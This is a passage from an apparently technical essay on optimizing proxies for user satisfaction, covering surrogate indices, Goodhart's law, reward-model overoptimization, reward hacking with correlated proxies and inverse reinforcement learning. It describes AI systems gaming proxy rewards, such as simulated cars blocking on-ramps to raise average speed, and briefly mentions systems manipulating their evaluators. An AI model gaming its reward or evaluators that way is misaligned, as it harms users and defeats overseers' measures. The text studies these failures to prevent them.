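A single group of similar users, 70% of whom are satisfied, shows why. Predicting "satisfied" for all of them is wrong 30% of the time and predicting "dissatisfied" is wrong 70% of the time, so predicting "dissatisfied" adds 0.4 to the error rate. Under the squared loss, the best score for the group is 0.4, with an average loss of 0.84. A model that predicts "dissatisfied" must give a score of zero or less, so its average loss is at least 1. The mistake therefore adds at least 0.16, or $0.4^2$, to the surrogate loss. Under the hinge loss, the lowest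 average loss is 0.6, so the same mistake adds at least 0.4. Averaging over all groups of users gives the theorem.

Statisticians call a loss classification-calibrated if minimizing it also brings the extra error to zero. *Non-asymptotic Excess Risk Bounds for Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* (2021) uses this property to derive guarantees for neural networks. The guarantee can be loose in practice. For the logistic loss, the usual choice in click prediction, *Statistical Consistency of Finite-dimensional Unregularized Linear Classification* (2012) gives a simple upper bound of $4\sqrt{r}$ on the extra error when the excess loss is $r$. At $r=0.04$ this allows an extra error of 0.8, which rules out very little. A network too small to represent the best rule will also keep some excess loss however much data it is trained on.

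The theorem uses the same label $y$ on both sides, so it does not cover training on one label to predict another, which is usually what happens with satisfaction. If a designer trains on clicks, the theorem bounds only the error in predicting clicks. If clicks and satisfaction disagree for a quarter of users, even a perfect predictor of clicks is wrong about satisfaction for that quarter.

Whether more data can repair this depends on how the labels go wrong. Let $\eta(x)$ be the probability that item $x$ satisfies a user, and suppose the recorded label is wrong with probability $\rho$, regardless of the item. The probability of a positive label is then

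$$(1-\rho)\,\eta(x)+\rho\,\big(1-\eta(x)\big)=\rho+(1-2\rho)\,\eta(x)$$

As long as $\rho$ is below one half, this probability exceeds one half exactly when $\eta(x)$ does, and it ranks items in the same order. Random mistakes slow learning but don't change what the model should predict, which may partly explain why a network could outperform the BM25 scores it learned from. But the errors caused by misleading titles depend on the item, so more data can't correct them.

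### A different outcome

Companies often want to know how a product change affects an outcome that takes months to appear, such as whether subscribers stay. They run a randomized experiment for a few weeks and look at a faster measure. *Evaluating for the long term* (2026), a study of industry practice, calls the simplest version an "autosurrogate". The analyst uses the short-run effect on a metric, perhaps multiplied by a conversion factor, to estimate the long-run effect on the same metric.

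The condition under which a short-term measure can replace the outcome comes from the biostatistician Ross Prentice, who stated it in 1989. Let $A$ indicate whether a user received the change, $S$ the short-term measure, $X$ what the company knew about the user beforehand, and $Y$ the outcome. Surrogacy requires

$$Y \perp A \mid S, X$$

In words, once the analyst knows $S$ and $X$, learning whether the user received the change adds no information about the outcome. The change must affect the outcome only through the surrogate.

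One measure rarely meets this condition, so Susan Athey and colleagues proposed combining many of them into a surrogate index. The analyst first uses historical data to estimate the expected outcome for each combination of short-term measures and user characteristics, $\mu(S,X)=\mathbb{E}[Y\mid S,X]$. The next step is to compute this prediction for everyone in the experiment and compare the two groups:

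$$\text{estimated effect}=\mathbb{E}[\mu(S,X)\mid A=1]-\mathbb{E}[\mu(S,X)\mid A=0]$$

*The Proximal Surrogate Index* (2026) lists three assumptions behind the method. First, nothing unobserved influences both who received the change and how they responded, which randomization ensures. Second, surrogacy holds. Third, the historical data are comparable with the experiment, meaning that the same $S$ and $X$ imply the same expected outcome in both.

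The historical data must also contain the outcome. For satisfaction this means using survey answers as $Y$, and the index then inherits their errors.

Suppose a video site considers autoplay, which starts the next video without asking. In past surveys, each extra minute of viewing went with 0.01 more points of satisfaction. Autoplay adds 10 minutes, so the index predicts a gain of 0.1. But viewers dislike losing control over what plays, and this lowers their satisfaction by 0.3 however long they watch:

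$$\underbrace{10\times 0.01}_{\text{through viewing time}}+\underbrace{(-0.3)}_{\text{autoplay itself}}=-0.2$$

The site would introduce a feature that makes its users less satisfied. A larger experiment would not help, because it would only estimate the 0.1 more precisely. The Bing bug made its metrics misleading in a similar way, because poor results affected users in ways that the number of queries did not measure.

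The designer can improve the index by adding a measure that reflects the annoyance, such as how often viewers stop a video within seconds of its start. *Nonparametric Jackknife Instrumental Variable Estimation and Confounding Robust Surrogate Indices* (2024) explains that surrogacy is easier to defend when the analyst includes more short-term outcomes, but that it also requires that no unobserved factor influence both the surrogate and the outcome. Suppose people with a free evening watch more and are also in a better mood. Part of the 0.01 per minute then reflects the free evening, and a minute of viewing itself might add only 0.004. A feature that acts entirely through viewing time would then add 0.04 instead of 0.1. If extra minutes were slightly harmful, the index would have the wrong sign. Statisticians call this the surrogate paradox, and the paper gives the example of a change that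 raises short-term engagement but lowers long-term retention.

*Targeting for long-term outcomes* (2020) used the index to estimate how an intervention affected subscribers' long-term revenue, then compared the estimates with actual revenue over periods of up to 18 months. After the first month, the estimates from the index were indistinguishable from those based on the real outcome. This is encouraging, but revenue is a favourable case because early payments form part of the total and the company can check its prediction by waiting. It can check a prediction of satisfaction only against later survey answers.

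Such a test also covers only a few given interventions. A system that searches thousands of policies for the highest index will tend to find ones whose index is too high.

### Goodhart's law and noisy proxies

The general form of this problem is Goodhart's law: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." It is named after the economist Charles Goodhart, who made a related remark about monetary policy in 1975. According to Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law. An independence-free and paradigm-agnostic formalisation*, Keith Hoskin reformulated it and Marilyn Strathern made it popular. The law is too sweeping, because the damage from targeting a measure depends on how the measure's errors behave.

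In the mildest case the proxy equals satisfaction plus independent noise, $P=U+Z$. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, derive the satisfaction that a given proxy score implies when both parts follow a normal distribution:

$$\mathbb{E}[U\mid P=p]=\mathbb{E}[U]+\big(p-\mathbb{E}[U]-\mathbb{E}[Z]\big)\,\frac{\text{Var}(U)}{\text{Var}(U)+\text{Var}(Z)}$$

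If $U$ and $Z$ both have mean 0 and variance 1, the fraction is one half. A response with a proxy score of 3 then has an expected satisfaction of 1.5, and the other 1.5 comes from $Z$. Suppose a system generates 100 responses and shows the one with the highest $P$. On average, its score is about 3.5 and its satisfaction about 1.8, whereas choosing by $U$ would have given 2.5. Choosing by $P$ from 10,000 responses raises average satisfaction to about 2.7. Stronger selection therefore still helps the user, even though the proxy score overestimates satisfaction.

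Heavy-tailed noise removes this gain. A distribution is heavy-tailed if the probability of very large values shrinks more slowly than any exponential function. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, prove that if the noise is independent of $U$, and its tail is sufficiently heavy and much heavier than that of $U$, then

$$\lim_{t\to\infty}\mathbb{E}[U\mid P\ge t]=\mathbb{E}[U]$$

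Selecting for an extreme proxy score then gives almost the same satisfaction as choosing at random. For example, suppose $U$ is standard normal and the noise exceeds any value $x$ above 1 with probability $1/x^2$. The noise exceeds 10 once in a hundred draws, while $U$ exceeds even 8 less than once in a quadrillion. Nearly all scores of at least 10 are therefore due to noise, and the responses that get them have close to average satisfaction. The expected $U$ is about 0.2 for scores of at least 10 and about 0.02 for scores of at least 100.

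Watch time can have errors like this, for example when someone falls asleep and the videos play all night. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) suggests that feedback loops between recommenders and their users might also produce heavy tails. One defence is to use a bounded quantity, such as a five-point rating or watch time capped per session, which limits the size of any single error. Kwa and colleagues also examined two reward models, which are trained on human judgements to supply the reward in reinforcement learning. The models' scores looked light-tailed, though one test on random text was ambiguous. This suggests that extreme errors are not the main problem in such models. The errors may still depend on quality, however, and Kwa and colleagues think they do.

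Majka and El-Mhamdi drop the assumption of independence. If $U$ and the error are jointly normal with variances $a$ and $b$ and covariance $c$, and $a$ is larger than $b$, then for large $p$

$$\mathbb{E}[U\mid P>p]\approx\frac{a+c}{a+b+2c}\;p$$

The numerator is the covariance between the proxy and satisfaction, so optimizing a normally distributed proxy that starts out positively correlated with satisfaction keeps raising satisfaction. The correlation among the highest-scoring items still falls towards zero, so this drop is not by itself a sign of harm.

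In the other example, the error is heavy-tailed and tends to be large when the goal is small. Clickbait might work this way if the worst videos have the most exaggerated titles. Optimizing the proxy then pushes the goal to its minimum. For one choice of parameters, the expected goal is 1 without selection, but falls to about 0.14 among items whose proxy exceeds 10 and to about 0.0001 among items whose proxy exceeds 100. In this family of examples, a lighter tail makes the goal fall faster, which is the opposite of what the results for independent errors would suggest.

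### Proxies that leave something out

Even without noise, a proxy can also fail if it omits some of the things users care about. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) describes the state of the world by $L$ attributes. The user's utility increases with every attribute, but a constraint such as limited attention prevents them all from increasing indefinitely. The designer gives the system a proxy that depends on only $J<L$ of them. The system can then always raise the proxy by lowering an omitted attribute slightly and spending the freed resources on an included one.

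They illustrate the model with a recommender that has four attributes: advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. Utility is the sum of the four, and the sum of their squares may not exceed 100. The proxy contains revenue and engagement quality, which are easier to measure than well-being. Suppose the site begins with high diversity and well-being, no attribute can fall below zero, and the system shifts resources evenly. These starting values are invented, but the rest follows from the constraint.

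| Stage | Revenue and engagement quality, each | Diversity and well-being, each | Proxy | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 7 | 2 | 16 |
| Midway | 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| Late | 7 | 1 | 14 | 16 |
| End | 7.07 | 0 | 14.14 | 14.14 |

Utility and the proxy both rise in the first half of the process. Past the midpoint, the proxy keeps rising while utility falls, a pattern known as overoptimization. Utility falls by almost 2 points over the last 0.14 points of proxy gain.

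In this example the floor of zero limits the damage. The theorem covers lower floors. It assumes that utility and the constraint are continuous and strictly increasing in every attribute, that the proxy is continuous and strictly increasing in the attributes it includes, and that the system pushes the proxy to its limit. It also assumes that for every utility level $u$, the set of feasible states with utility at least $u$ is compact, meaning closed and bounded. Roughly, a large enough change in any direction leads to a state that is either impossible or bad. Under these assumptions, for any $u$, however low, utility eventually falls to $u$ or below if some omitted attribute has a low enough floor. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also prove the converse, that without compactness some incomplete proxy and some path avoid this result.

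The assumption that the set is compact is fairly mild, since diminishing returns and some technical conditions are enough to guarantee it. The assumption of a low floor is more doubtful for satisfaction, because a user who dislikes a search engine can switch to another, which limits how badly the engine can treat that user. It is more plausible when users cannot easily leave or do not notice the harm. The theorem also describes the limit of complete optimization, whereas a real system may stop near the midpoint of the table, and the theorem does not specify where that point is.

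One remedy is to forbid the system to change the omitted attributes. Every gain in a suitable proxy is then a gain in utility, but the designer has to protect a long list of things that nobody has written down. The other remedy is to update the proxy as conditions change. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell define an attribute's sensitivity as the utility gained from raising it, divided by the resources this uses:

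$$\text{sensitivity of } i=\frac{\partial \text{utility}/\partial s_i}{\partial \text{constraint}/\partial s_i}$$

At each step the designer includes the $J$ attributes with the highest sensitivity, lets the system optimize for a short time, and chooses again. In the recommender, the sensitivity of an attribute with value $s_i$ is $1/(2s_i)$, so the attributes with the lowest values have the highest sensitivity. At the start these are revenue and engagement quality, so the original proxy is the right one. At the midpoint all four sensitivities are equal. A designer who checked then would stop at a utility of 20, the highest the constraint permits.

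The guarantee holds only if the system changes things slowly compared with the updates and never wastes resources. Without the second requirement, the best worst-case strategy is to switch the system off immediately. The designer must also know which attributes users currently care about most, including those the proxy omits. YouTube's move from clicks to watch time, and then to surveys, resembles this updating, though each revision took years.

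### Overoptimization curves

In 2022 Gao and colleagues measured how overoptimization develops in language models. Tracking human opinion throughout training would have been expensive, so they used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human judges. They trained smaller proxy models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on the gold model's labels for 100,000 pairs of responses. They then optimized a chatbot against each proxy and tracked the chatbot's gold score.

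They used two methods of optimization. Best-of-$n$ sampling generates $n$ responses and keeps the one with the highest proxy score. Reinforcement learning changes the model itself. To measure how far the result had moved from the initial policy $\pi_0$, they used the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence,

$$D_{\text{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0)=\sum_{y}\pi(y)\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_0(y)}$$

which is zero when the two policies are identical and grows as the new one favours responses that the old one rarely gave. With $d=\sqrt{D_{\text{KL}}}$, the gold scores followed these curves:

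$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d)=d\,(\alpha-\beta d),\qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d)=d\,(\alpha-\beta\log d)$$

In both methods, $\alpha$ governs the early gain and $\beta$ the later decline, but the coefficients' values differ between them. For best-of-$n$, the gold score peaks at $d=\alpha/(2\beta)$. With illustrative values of $\alpha=1$ and $\beta=0.2$, it peaks at $d=2.5$ and returns to its starting value at $d=5$, while the proxy score continues to rise. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-$n$ formula using data up to $n=1{,}000$ and confirmed its prediction up to $n=60{,}000$.

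Larger proxy models and more training data reduced the decline. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, the proxies learned almost nothing. A penalty on KL divergence, the standard precaution, had the same effect on the gold score as stopping early. Independent normal noise cannot explain the decline, since under the formula for $\mathbb{E}[U\mid P=p]$ satisfaction never falls as the proxy rises. Gao and colleagues attribute most of the decline to responses unlike any in the proxy's training data. For example, if longer answers were always better in that data, the proxy may keep rewarding length far beyond the point where it helps.

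Direct optimization could fail in the same way if it uses a proxy model fitted to users' own satisfaction ratings. However, the curves compare one model with another. They do not measure the difference between what judges approve and what they actually want, or cover systems that manipulate their evaluators, something Gao and colleagues thought the models of the time could not do.

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the formula for the reinforcement learning curves also fits methods that train on preferences without a separate reward model. Kwa and colleagues showed that limiting the KL divergence gives no protection against heavy-tailed errors, because a policy can then obtain an arbitrarily high proxy reward while staying arbitrarily close to the original policy and being no more useful.

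Gao and colleagues had found no clean rule for the amount of training data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, propose one. They treat the quality of responses as independent normal draws with standard deviation $\sigma$, and prove that a system trained on $N$ comparisons and limited to a KL divergence of $K$ can improve by at most

$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\;\log(1+2pN)\}}$$

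where $p$ is the share of responses that are relevant to a given prompt. The comparisons identify good responses only among those they cover, and the best of $m$ normal draws lies roughly $\sqrt{2\log m}$ standard deviations above the average. Moving further from the original policy than the data can support brings no benefit and risks overoptimization. The sensible limit on KL divergence therefore grows with the logarithm of the data, so ten times as many comparisons justify raising it by only about 2.3.

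They tested the rule with a gold model of 70 billion parameters and between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. The peak gold score followed $\sqrt{\log N}$, with $R^2$ between 0.95 and 0.99, but for the smallest proxy model $\log N$ fitted about equally well. If the gain is proportional to $\sqrt{\log N}$, the 500-fold increase from 600 to 300,000 comparisons raises it by only 40%. As in 2022, no human judged the responses.

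### Correlated proxies

These results do not establish what makes a proxy reasonable. *Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) bases its definition on how designers choose a proxy, which is to look at how people or existing systems behave and pick a quantity that goes with good results there. The paper calls a reward an $r$-correlated proxy if its correlation with the true reward is $r>0$ across the situations and actions that occur under a base policy, such as the system now in use. The proxy is hackable if a policy that maximizes it earns less true reward than the base policy.

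In one simulation, a few self-driving cars regulate traffic on a highway. The true goal is short commutes, and the proxy is average speed. The two correlate when cars drive as people do. But a system that maximizes average speed parks cars on the on-ramps, so that highway traffic flows freely while everyone behind the parked cars waits indefinitely. Human drivers almost never do this, so the correlation found in human driving gives no information about what happens to commutes when cars block the ramps.

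The definition leads to a guarantee. Let $\Delta_P$ and $\Delta_U$ be the changes in proxy and true reward relative to the base policy, each in standard deviations. Then

$$\Delta_U\;\ge\;\frac{1}{r}\Big(\Delta_P-\sqrt{(1-r^2)\,\chi^2}\Big)$$

Here $\chi^2$ measures how much more often the new policy reaches situations and takes actions that were rare under the base policy. The bound does not apply to policies that do things the base policy never did. With $r=0.8$, $\Delta_P=0.9$ and $\chi^2=1$, the true reward rises by at least 0.38. If the same proxy gain requires a larger departure from the base policy, with $\chi^2=4$, the bound is negative and no longer guarantees an improvement.

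Laidlaw and colleagues therefore subtract a penalty for $\chi^2$ from the proxy during training. The table shows the resulting true rewards (higher is better) in four of their five test environments.

| Environment | Base policy | Proxy alone | Proxy with $\chi^2$ penalty | Trained on true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic (thousands) | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.15 | −0.93 |
| Pandemic restrictions | −12.26 | −29.57 | −10.68 | −2.65 |
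| Insulin dosing (thousands) | −72.6 | −599.0 | −47.6 | −43.4 |
| Chatbot | 16.37 | 9.16 | 16.94 | not tested |

Maximizing the proxy alone did worse than the base policy every time, while adding the $\chi^2$ penalty did better. For the chatbot, the usual KL penalty reached 16.81, so the advantage of $\chi^2$ there is small. The results are also for each penalty at the strength that gave the highest true reward. A designer who cannot observe the true reward would have to choose the strength another way.

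Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, regard this method's worst-case guarantee as weak. They ask how badly a policy could do under any true reward that has correlation $r$ with the proxy, and train the policy to do as well as possible in that worst case. In the same notation, their bound is

$$\Delta_U\;\ge\;r\,\Delta_P-\sqrt{1-r^2}\,\sqrt{\chi^2-\Delta_P^2}$$

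In the example with $\chi^2=1$, it raises the guaranteed gain from 0.38 to 0.46. With $\chi^2=4$, it still guarantees nothing. Liu and colleagues report that it gave better worst-case results than the earlier method in their experiments, but these results depend on a suitable value for $r$.

*Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) instead corrects the proxy with feedback, much as Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell recommend. It proves that, under its assumptions, the repaired proxy is not hackable by Laidlaw and colleagues' definition.

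A designer cannot calculate $r$ for satisfaction because the calculation requires $U$. Surveying a sample of users instead gives the proxy's correlation with the satisfaction they report, and only for the system they have tried.

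## Inferring the user's objective from behaviour

Designers must choose something to optimize even when they cannot calculate how well a proxy tracks satisfaction. Li and colleagues use inverse reinforcement learning to infer the reward that would explain users' behaviour, rather than writing an objective by hand or asking users for ratings.

### The user as the agent

When researchers apply reinforcement learning to search or dialogue, they usually treat the system as the agent and the user as part of its environment. Li and colleagues reverse these roles because the user is the one who benefits from the interaction. A state $s$ is what the system shows, such as a start page or a results page. An action $a$ is what the user does next, such as typing a query or clicking a link. The system then moves to a new state $s'$ with probability $T(s'\mid s,a)$, and the user receives a reward $r(s')$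 that nobody else can observe.

The designer cannot change what users find rewarding but can change $T$, the system's responses. Li and colleagues define the quality of a system as the value it offers to a user who makes the best possible use of it, and look for the responses that make this value as large as possible:

$$V_*(T)=\max_{\pi}\;\mathbb{E}_{\pi,T}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t R_{t+1}\right],\qquad T^*=\arg\max_T V_*(T)$$

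Here $\pi$ is the user's policy, not the system's. The search for $T^*$ needs limits, because without them the best system would send the user straight to the most rewarding state. A travel site, for example, cannot take a visitor directly from the home page to a confirmed hotel booking, because the visitor has to enter payment details first.

Consider a user on a results page. A click reaches the answer with probability $p$. The answer is worth 1 and ends the session. After a failed click the user is back on the results page and tries again, and the discount factor is 0.9. The value $V$ of being on the results page then satisfies $V=p+0.9(1-p)V$, so

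$$V=\frac{p}{1-0.9(1-p)}$$

If the designer improves the engine so that $p$ rises from 0.3 to 0.8, the value rises from 0.81 to 0.98. Users eventually find the answer in both cases, so the whole gain comes from finding it sooner, after an average of 1.25 clicks instead of 3.3.

### The Interactive System Optimizer

Li and colleagues call their algorithm the Interactive System Optimizer (ISO). Each round begins with a log of trajectories, which are sequences of states and actions without any ratings. To recover the reward, they describe each state by a list of features $\phi(s)$ and assume that the reward is a weighted sum of them, $r(s)=\theta^{\top}\phi(s)$. They estimate the weights $\theta$ by maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning, a method that Ziebart and colleagues published in 2008. It gives a trajectory $\zeta$ the probability

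$$\mathbb{P}(\zeta\mid\theta)=\frac{1}{Z(\theta)}\exp\left(\sum_{t}\theta^{\top}\phi(S_t)\right)$$

where $Z(\theta)$ makes the probabilities add up to 1. Trajectories with the same total reward are equally likely, and each additional unit of reward makes a trajectory about 2.7 times as likely. Users can therefore make mistakes, but costly mistakes should be rare. The algorithm chooses the weights that make the logged trajectories most probable. In effect, it raises the weight of a feature whenever the log contains more of that feature than the current weights predict.

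Ordinary reinforcement learning then computes how a user with this reward would behave. Next, ISO swaps the roles of user and system.

| | Recovering the reward | Improving the system |
|---|---|---|
| Agent | User | System |
| State | The current page | The current page and the user's action |
| Action | What the user does | The next page |
| What determines the response | The system's transitions $T$ | The user's policy $\pi$ |
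| Reward | $r(s)$ | The same $r(s)$ |

In the right-hand column, the transitions $T$ are the system's policy, so any standard reinforcement learning method can improve them. The designer releases the improved system, users adjust to it, and the designer logs their new behaviour for the next round. This repeats until neither the system nor its users change any more. Li and colleagues want each change to be gradual, since users have trouble following sudden changes to an interface.

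### Different rewards for the same behaviour

The method depends on assigning the reward to the right state. Suppose the user in the search example can also leave at any time, which has a value of 0. In the log, the user keeps clicking until the answer appears. A reward of 1 for the answer explains this, but so does a reward of 1 for every view of the results page. A user who enjoyed results pages would also rather click than leave, because a failed click brings the page back. With the second reward, the value of the engine is $1/(1-0.9(1-p))$.

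| Chance $p$ that a click reaches the answer | Value if the answer is the reward | Value if the results page is the reward |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.98 | 1.22 |
| 0.3 | 0.81 | 2.70 |
| 0 | 0 | 10 |

A designer who trusts the second explanation will make the engine worse until it never delivers an answer. Li and colleagues' assumption that continued use indicates satisfaction can lead to this mistake, because users of a poor engine spend most of their time on the results page. The designer may not see the mistake in the next log, because if users lose nothing by clicking, they keep clicking as long as $p$ is above zero.

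Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, explain that under most models of behaviour, several rewards fit the same actions. This matters little to someone who only wants to imitate those actions. But ISO uses the reward to judge systems that do not exist yet, and the candidate rewards can give completely different evaluations of those systems. Skalse and Abate cite work by Cao and colleagues showing that observing behaviour in several environments reduces the ambiguity. In the example, the designer could add a button that leads straight to the answer. People who want the answer would press it, and people who enjoy results pages would not. Every ISO release is also a new environment, but ISO does not design releases to distinguish between the candidate rewards.

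Taken literally, the formula also conflates the user's wishes with the system's performance. At $p=0.3$, a session with one more results page is 0.7 times as likely. The formula can represent this only as a reward, so it gives the results page a weight of $\log 0.7\approx-0.36$. If the engine improved and $p$ rose to 0.8, the weight would become $\log 0.2\approx-1.61$, and the same user would appear to dislike results pages more.

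A later variant, maximum causal entropy, avoids this by modelling only the agent's choices and taking the environment's responses as given. *When Chatbots Accommodate* (2026) uses it to audit companion chatbots, because identical replies can lead to different outcomes for different users. The chatbot is the agent and the user's latest message is the state. The researchers infer an "effective reward" that best explains the chatbot's replies, but caution that transcripts cannot reveal the objective the company trained it on. Likewise, a reward inferred for a user summarizes their behaviour and may differ from what they want.

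### Results in simulation

Li and colleagues tested ISO on 40 randomly generated systems, each with 64 states and 4 actions. A random quarter of the states had a reward of 1 and the rest had none. Each action could lead to 2, 8 or 32 next states, and the algorithm could change only their probabilities. Every round used 15,000 trajectories of 30 to 40 steps. The table shows the value of the system to a user who behaves optimally, before ISO and after roughly 100 rounds.

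| Possible next states | Before | After, with scored trajectories | After, without scores | After, without scores, 60% perverse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32 | 1.50 | 4.21 | 2.45 | 1.92 |
| 8 | 1.98 | 4.21 | 4.04 | 3.41 |
| 2 | 2.92 | 4.08 | 3.86 | 3.71 |

In the last column, 60% of the trajectories came from users who did the opposite of what would serve them. For 32 next states, the paper lists the improvement with scores as 281%, but this is the final value as a percentage of the initial one, so the increase is 181%. Without scores, the increase is 63%, about a third as much. Every trajectory's score was taken without error from the true reward, so 4.21 is an upper limit on what a satisfaction survey could achieve.

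With 32 possible next states, users can take so many paths that the algorithm has trouble inferring the reward behind them. The inferred reward became less accurate over successive rounds because optimization led most users through the same few states, so each new log contained less variety.

The good results with perverse users are surprising. They may arise because optimization makes a system more predictable, which helps users even if the designer has the wrong reward. If each of the four actions leads reliably to one random state, at least one of those states carries a reward in $1-0.75^4\approx68\%$ of cases, and a user who knows the system will choose it. The initial values fit this explanation, since they are higher for systems with fewer possible next states, which are more predictable. A run with a deliberately wrong reward would show how much of the gain comes from predictability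 alone, but Li and colleagues do not report one.

A larger simulation used neural networks to represent the user, the system and the reward. ISO improved the system there too. But the gains were small when the true reward was random, and the average return in some runs fell after the first round.

Neither simulation involved real users. In the first, apart from deliberate errors, the simulated users followed the same kind of noisy optimality that the inference assumes, which made the reward easier to recover than it would be from people. Li and colleagues acknowledge that their simulations may differ from real systems and that collecting enough good trajectories could be expensive.

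### Mistakes and wishes

Real users don't always choose the best action for their goals, so the algorithm has to decide which of their actions were mistakes. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, isolates this difficulty in what he calls the easy goal inference problem. An algorithm with unlimited computing power is given a complete table of what a person would do in every situation, and it must find any reasonable approximation to what the person wants. Christiano considers even this simplified problem wide open. A more accurate model of behaviour doesn't solve it, because even a perfect model would reproduce the person's mistakes. To improve on what the person does, the algorithm needs a separate model of how people make mistakes, which Christiano considers the main part of the problem.

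Someone who scrolls through a video app from 11 p.m. to 1 a.m. may value the videos more than sleep, or may value sleep more but lack the self-control to stop. The log is the same in both cases. An algorithm could try to learn the reward and the error model together, but Skalse and Abate report a result by Armstrong and Mindermann that degenerate solutions always remain if the algorithm learns both from a single stream of behaviour and prefers the simplest combination.

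The objection has less force in narrow settings. Christiano accepts that a simple error model can be good enough for driving from one place to another, though probably not for running a company. Looking up a train time is similarly narrow, unlike spending an evening on a social media feed, because people have few reasons to open a timetable other than wanting to know when the train leaves. A wrong model of behaviour can cause large errors in the inferred reward, but making the model more accurate reduces them, according to Skalse and Abate's account of a 2021 study by Chan and colleagues.

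The objection also matters less when the behaviour comes from experts who are trying to set a good example. The 2025 survey *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training* describes methods that learn a reward model for chatbots from expert demonstrations instead of comparisons between answers. An expert's answers are already useful to copy, but a user's clicks are not, because the designer wants to know which system would be better for the user, not what the user will click next.

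Users may also still be finding out what they like. Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026), in *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent*, study an observer who watches someone learn by trial and error. They first assume a no-regret learner, meaning one whose average shortfall from the best choice shrinks to zero. If the person is choosing among film genres, the observer can do well by guessing that the latest choice is the best one. But no algorithm can guarantee an accurate estimate of the rewards themselves. If the person ends up watching only thrillers, the log doesn't show whether comedies are almost as good or much worse. A designer would need to know this to decide what to offer when the thrillers run out.

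Inference is more promising if the person chooses each option $a$ with a probability proportional to $e^{\beta R(a)}$, which is known as Boltzmann rationality. With $\beta=1$, someone who picks thrillers twice as often as comedies values them $\log 2\approx0.69$ more. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that an observer can recover the rewards from such frequencies as the person's own estimates stabilize. This works because the person is inconsistent, so the observer can learn how good comedies are from the times the person picks one. But the observer must know that the person makes mistakes in this particular way, and Christiano thinks this kind of knowledge is missing.

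### Users with different goals

ISO also treats the log as if a single user had produced it. Suppose 60% of the people who search for "jaguar" choose a page about the animal and 40% choose one about the car. The maximum-entropy formula models these choices as those of one user who values the animal page more by $\log(0.6/0.4)\approx0.41$ and sometimes picks the car page by mistake. A system that optimizes this reward sends everyone to the animal page. Li and colleagues suggest adding facts about the user to the description of each state, but they did not test this.

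In recommendation, *GraphRAG-IRL* (2026) treats each user's sequence of interactions as demonstrations of preference, learns a reward model from these sequences, and combines it with a language model's judgement of the candidate items. The system must pick the one item the user went on to engage with from among random alternatives. Success shows that the inferred reward predicts engagement, but a model of clicks could also do this.

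Other researchers try to estimate satisfaction itself. *Inverse Theory of Mind Modeling for Content Recommendation* (2026) mentions "mental reward models", which use inverse reinforcement learning to infer users' internal satisfaction. Checking such a model still requires evidence of satisfaction beyond the behaviour used to estimate it.

### Users who stay longer than they want to

*The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) compares a platform that takes continued use as a sign of satisfaction to a host who refills a bowl of crisps because the guests have emptied it, although some of them may have been hoping the host would take it away.

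In their model each user has two decision-makers. System 1 is impulsive and responds only to the current item. System 2 thinks ahead, and Kleinberg and colleagues treat its preferences as the user's real ones. System 2 gets an average value of $\bar v$ from each item until it has had enough, and after each item it wants to continue with probability $q$. Time on the platform costs $W$ per item, which is what the user could have gained by doing something else. With probability $p$, an item appeals to system 1, and the user moves on to the next item without considering whether to stop. The expected utility and session length of a user who visits are

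$$\mathbb{E}[\text{utility}]=\frac{\bar v-W}{1-q}-\frac{pW}{1-p},\qquad \mathbb{E}[\text{length}]=\frac{1}{1-q}+\frac{p}{1-p}$$

The first term in each formula covers the part of the session that system 2 wants. The second covers the rest, when only impulse keeps the user there. System 2 also decides whether to visit, and the user stays away if the expected utility is negative. The following figures use $\bar v=2$ and $W=1$.

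| | $q$ | $p$ | Items per session | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original platform | 0.80 | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| Content of more lasting interest | 0.89 | 0 | 9 | 9 |
| More compulsive content | 0.80 | 0.80 | 9 | 1 |
| Still more compulsive content | 0.80 | 0.85 | 0 | 0 |

Two of these changes lengthen sessions from 5 items to 9. One nearly doubles the user's utility and the other removes most of it, but a platform that measures only session length cannot distinguish them. If the platform keeps making its content more compulsive, sessions grow to 10 items and utility falls to zero. Beyond that point, the user quits. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that when a platform can change only $p$, the setting that maximizes engagement always leaves the user with zero utility.

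In this model, compulsive content can benefit users if it is also more enjoyable. With $\bar v=2+0.8p$, for example, utility rises from 5 to 6 as $p$ goes from 0 to 0.5. It then falls to zero at $p\approx0.9$, where sessions are longest, at 13.6 items. As in the overoptimization examples above, engagement is a good guide to utility at first but becomes unreliable as $p$ increases.

The platform in the model tries to maximize users' utility but fails because it misinterprets their behaviour. ISO could fail in the same way. System 2 decides whether to visit, so that decision is more informative than the length of the session. But a visit shows only that expected utility is positive, not how large it is. Utility in this model is also broader than satisfaction, because it subtracts the value of what the user could have done instead.

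Users can try to correct the algorithm themselves. *The Burden of Interactive Alignment with Inconsistent Preferences* (2025) studies users who decide by reflection whether to engage with an item but by impulse how long to stay. It examines how much weight these users must give to the future to align an engagement-driven algorithm with their interests. A user who cares too little about the future will not skip a tempting video today to get better recommendations tomorrow.

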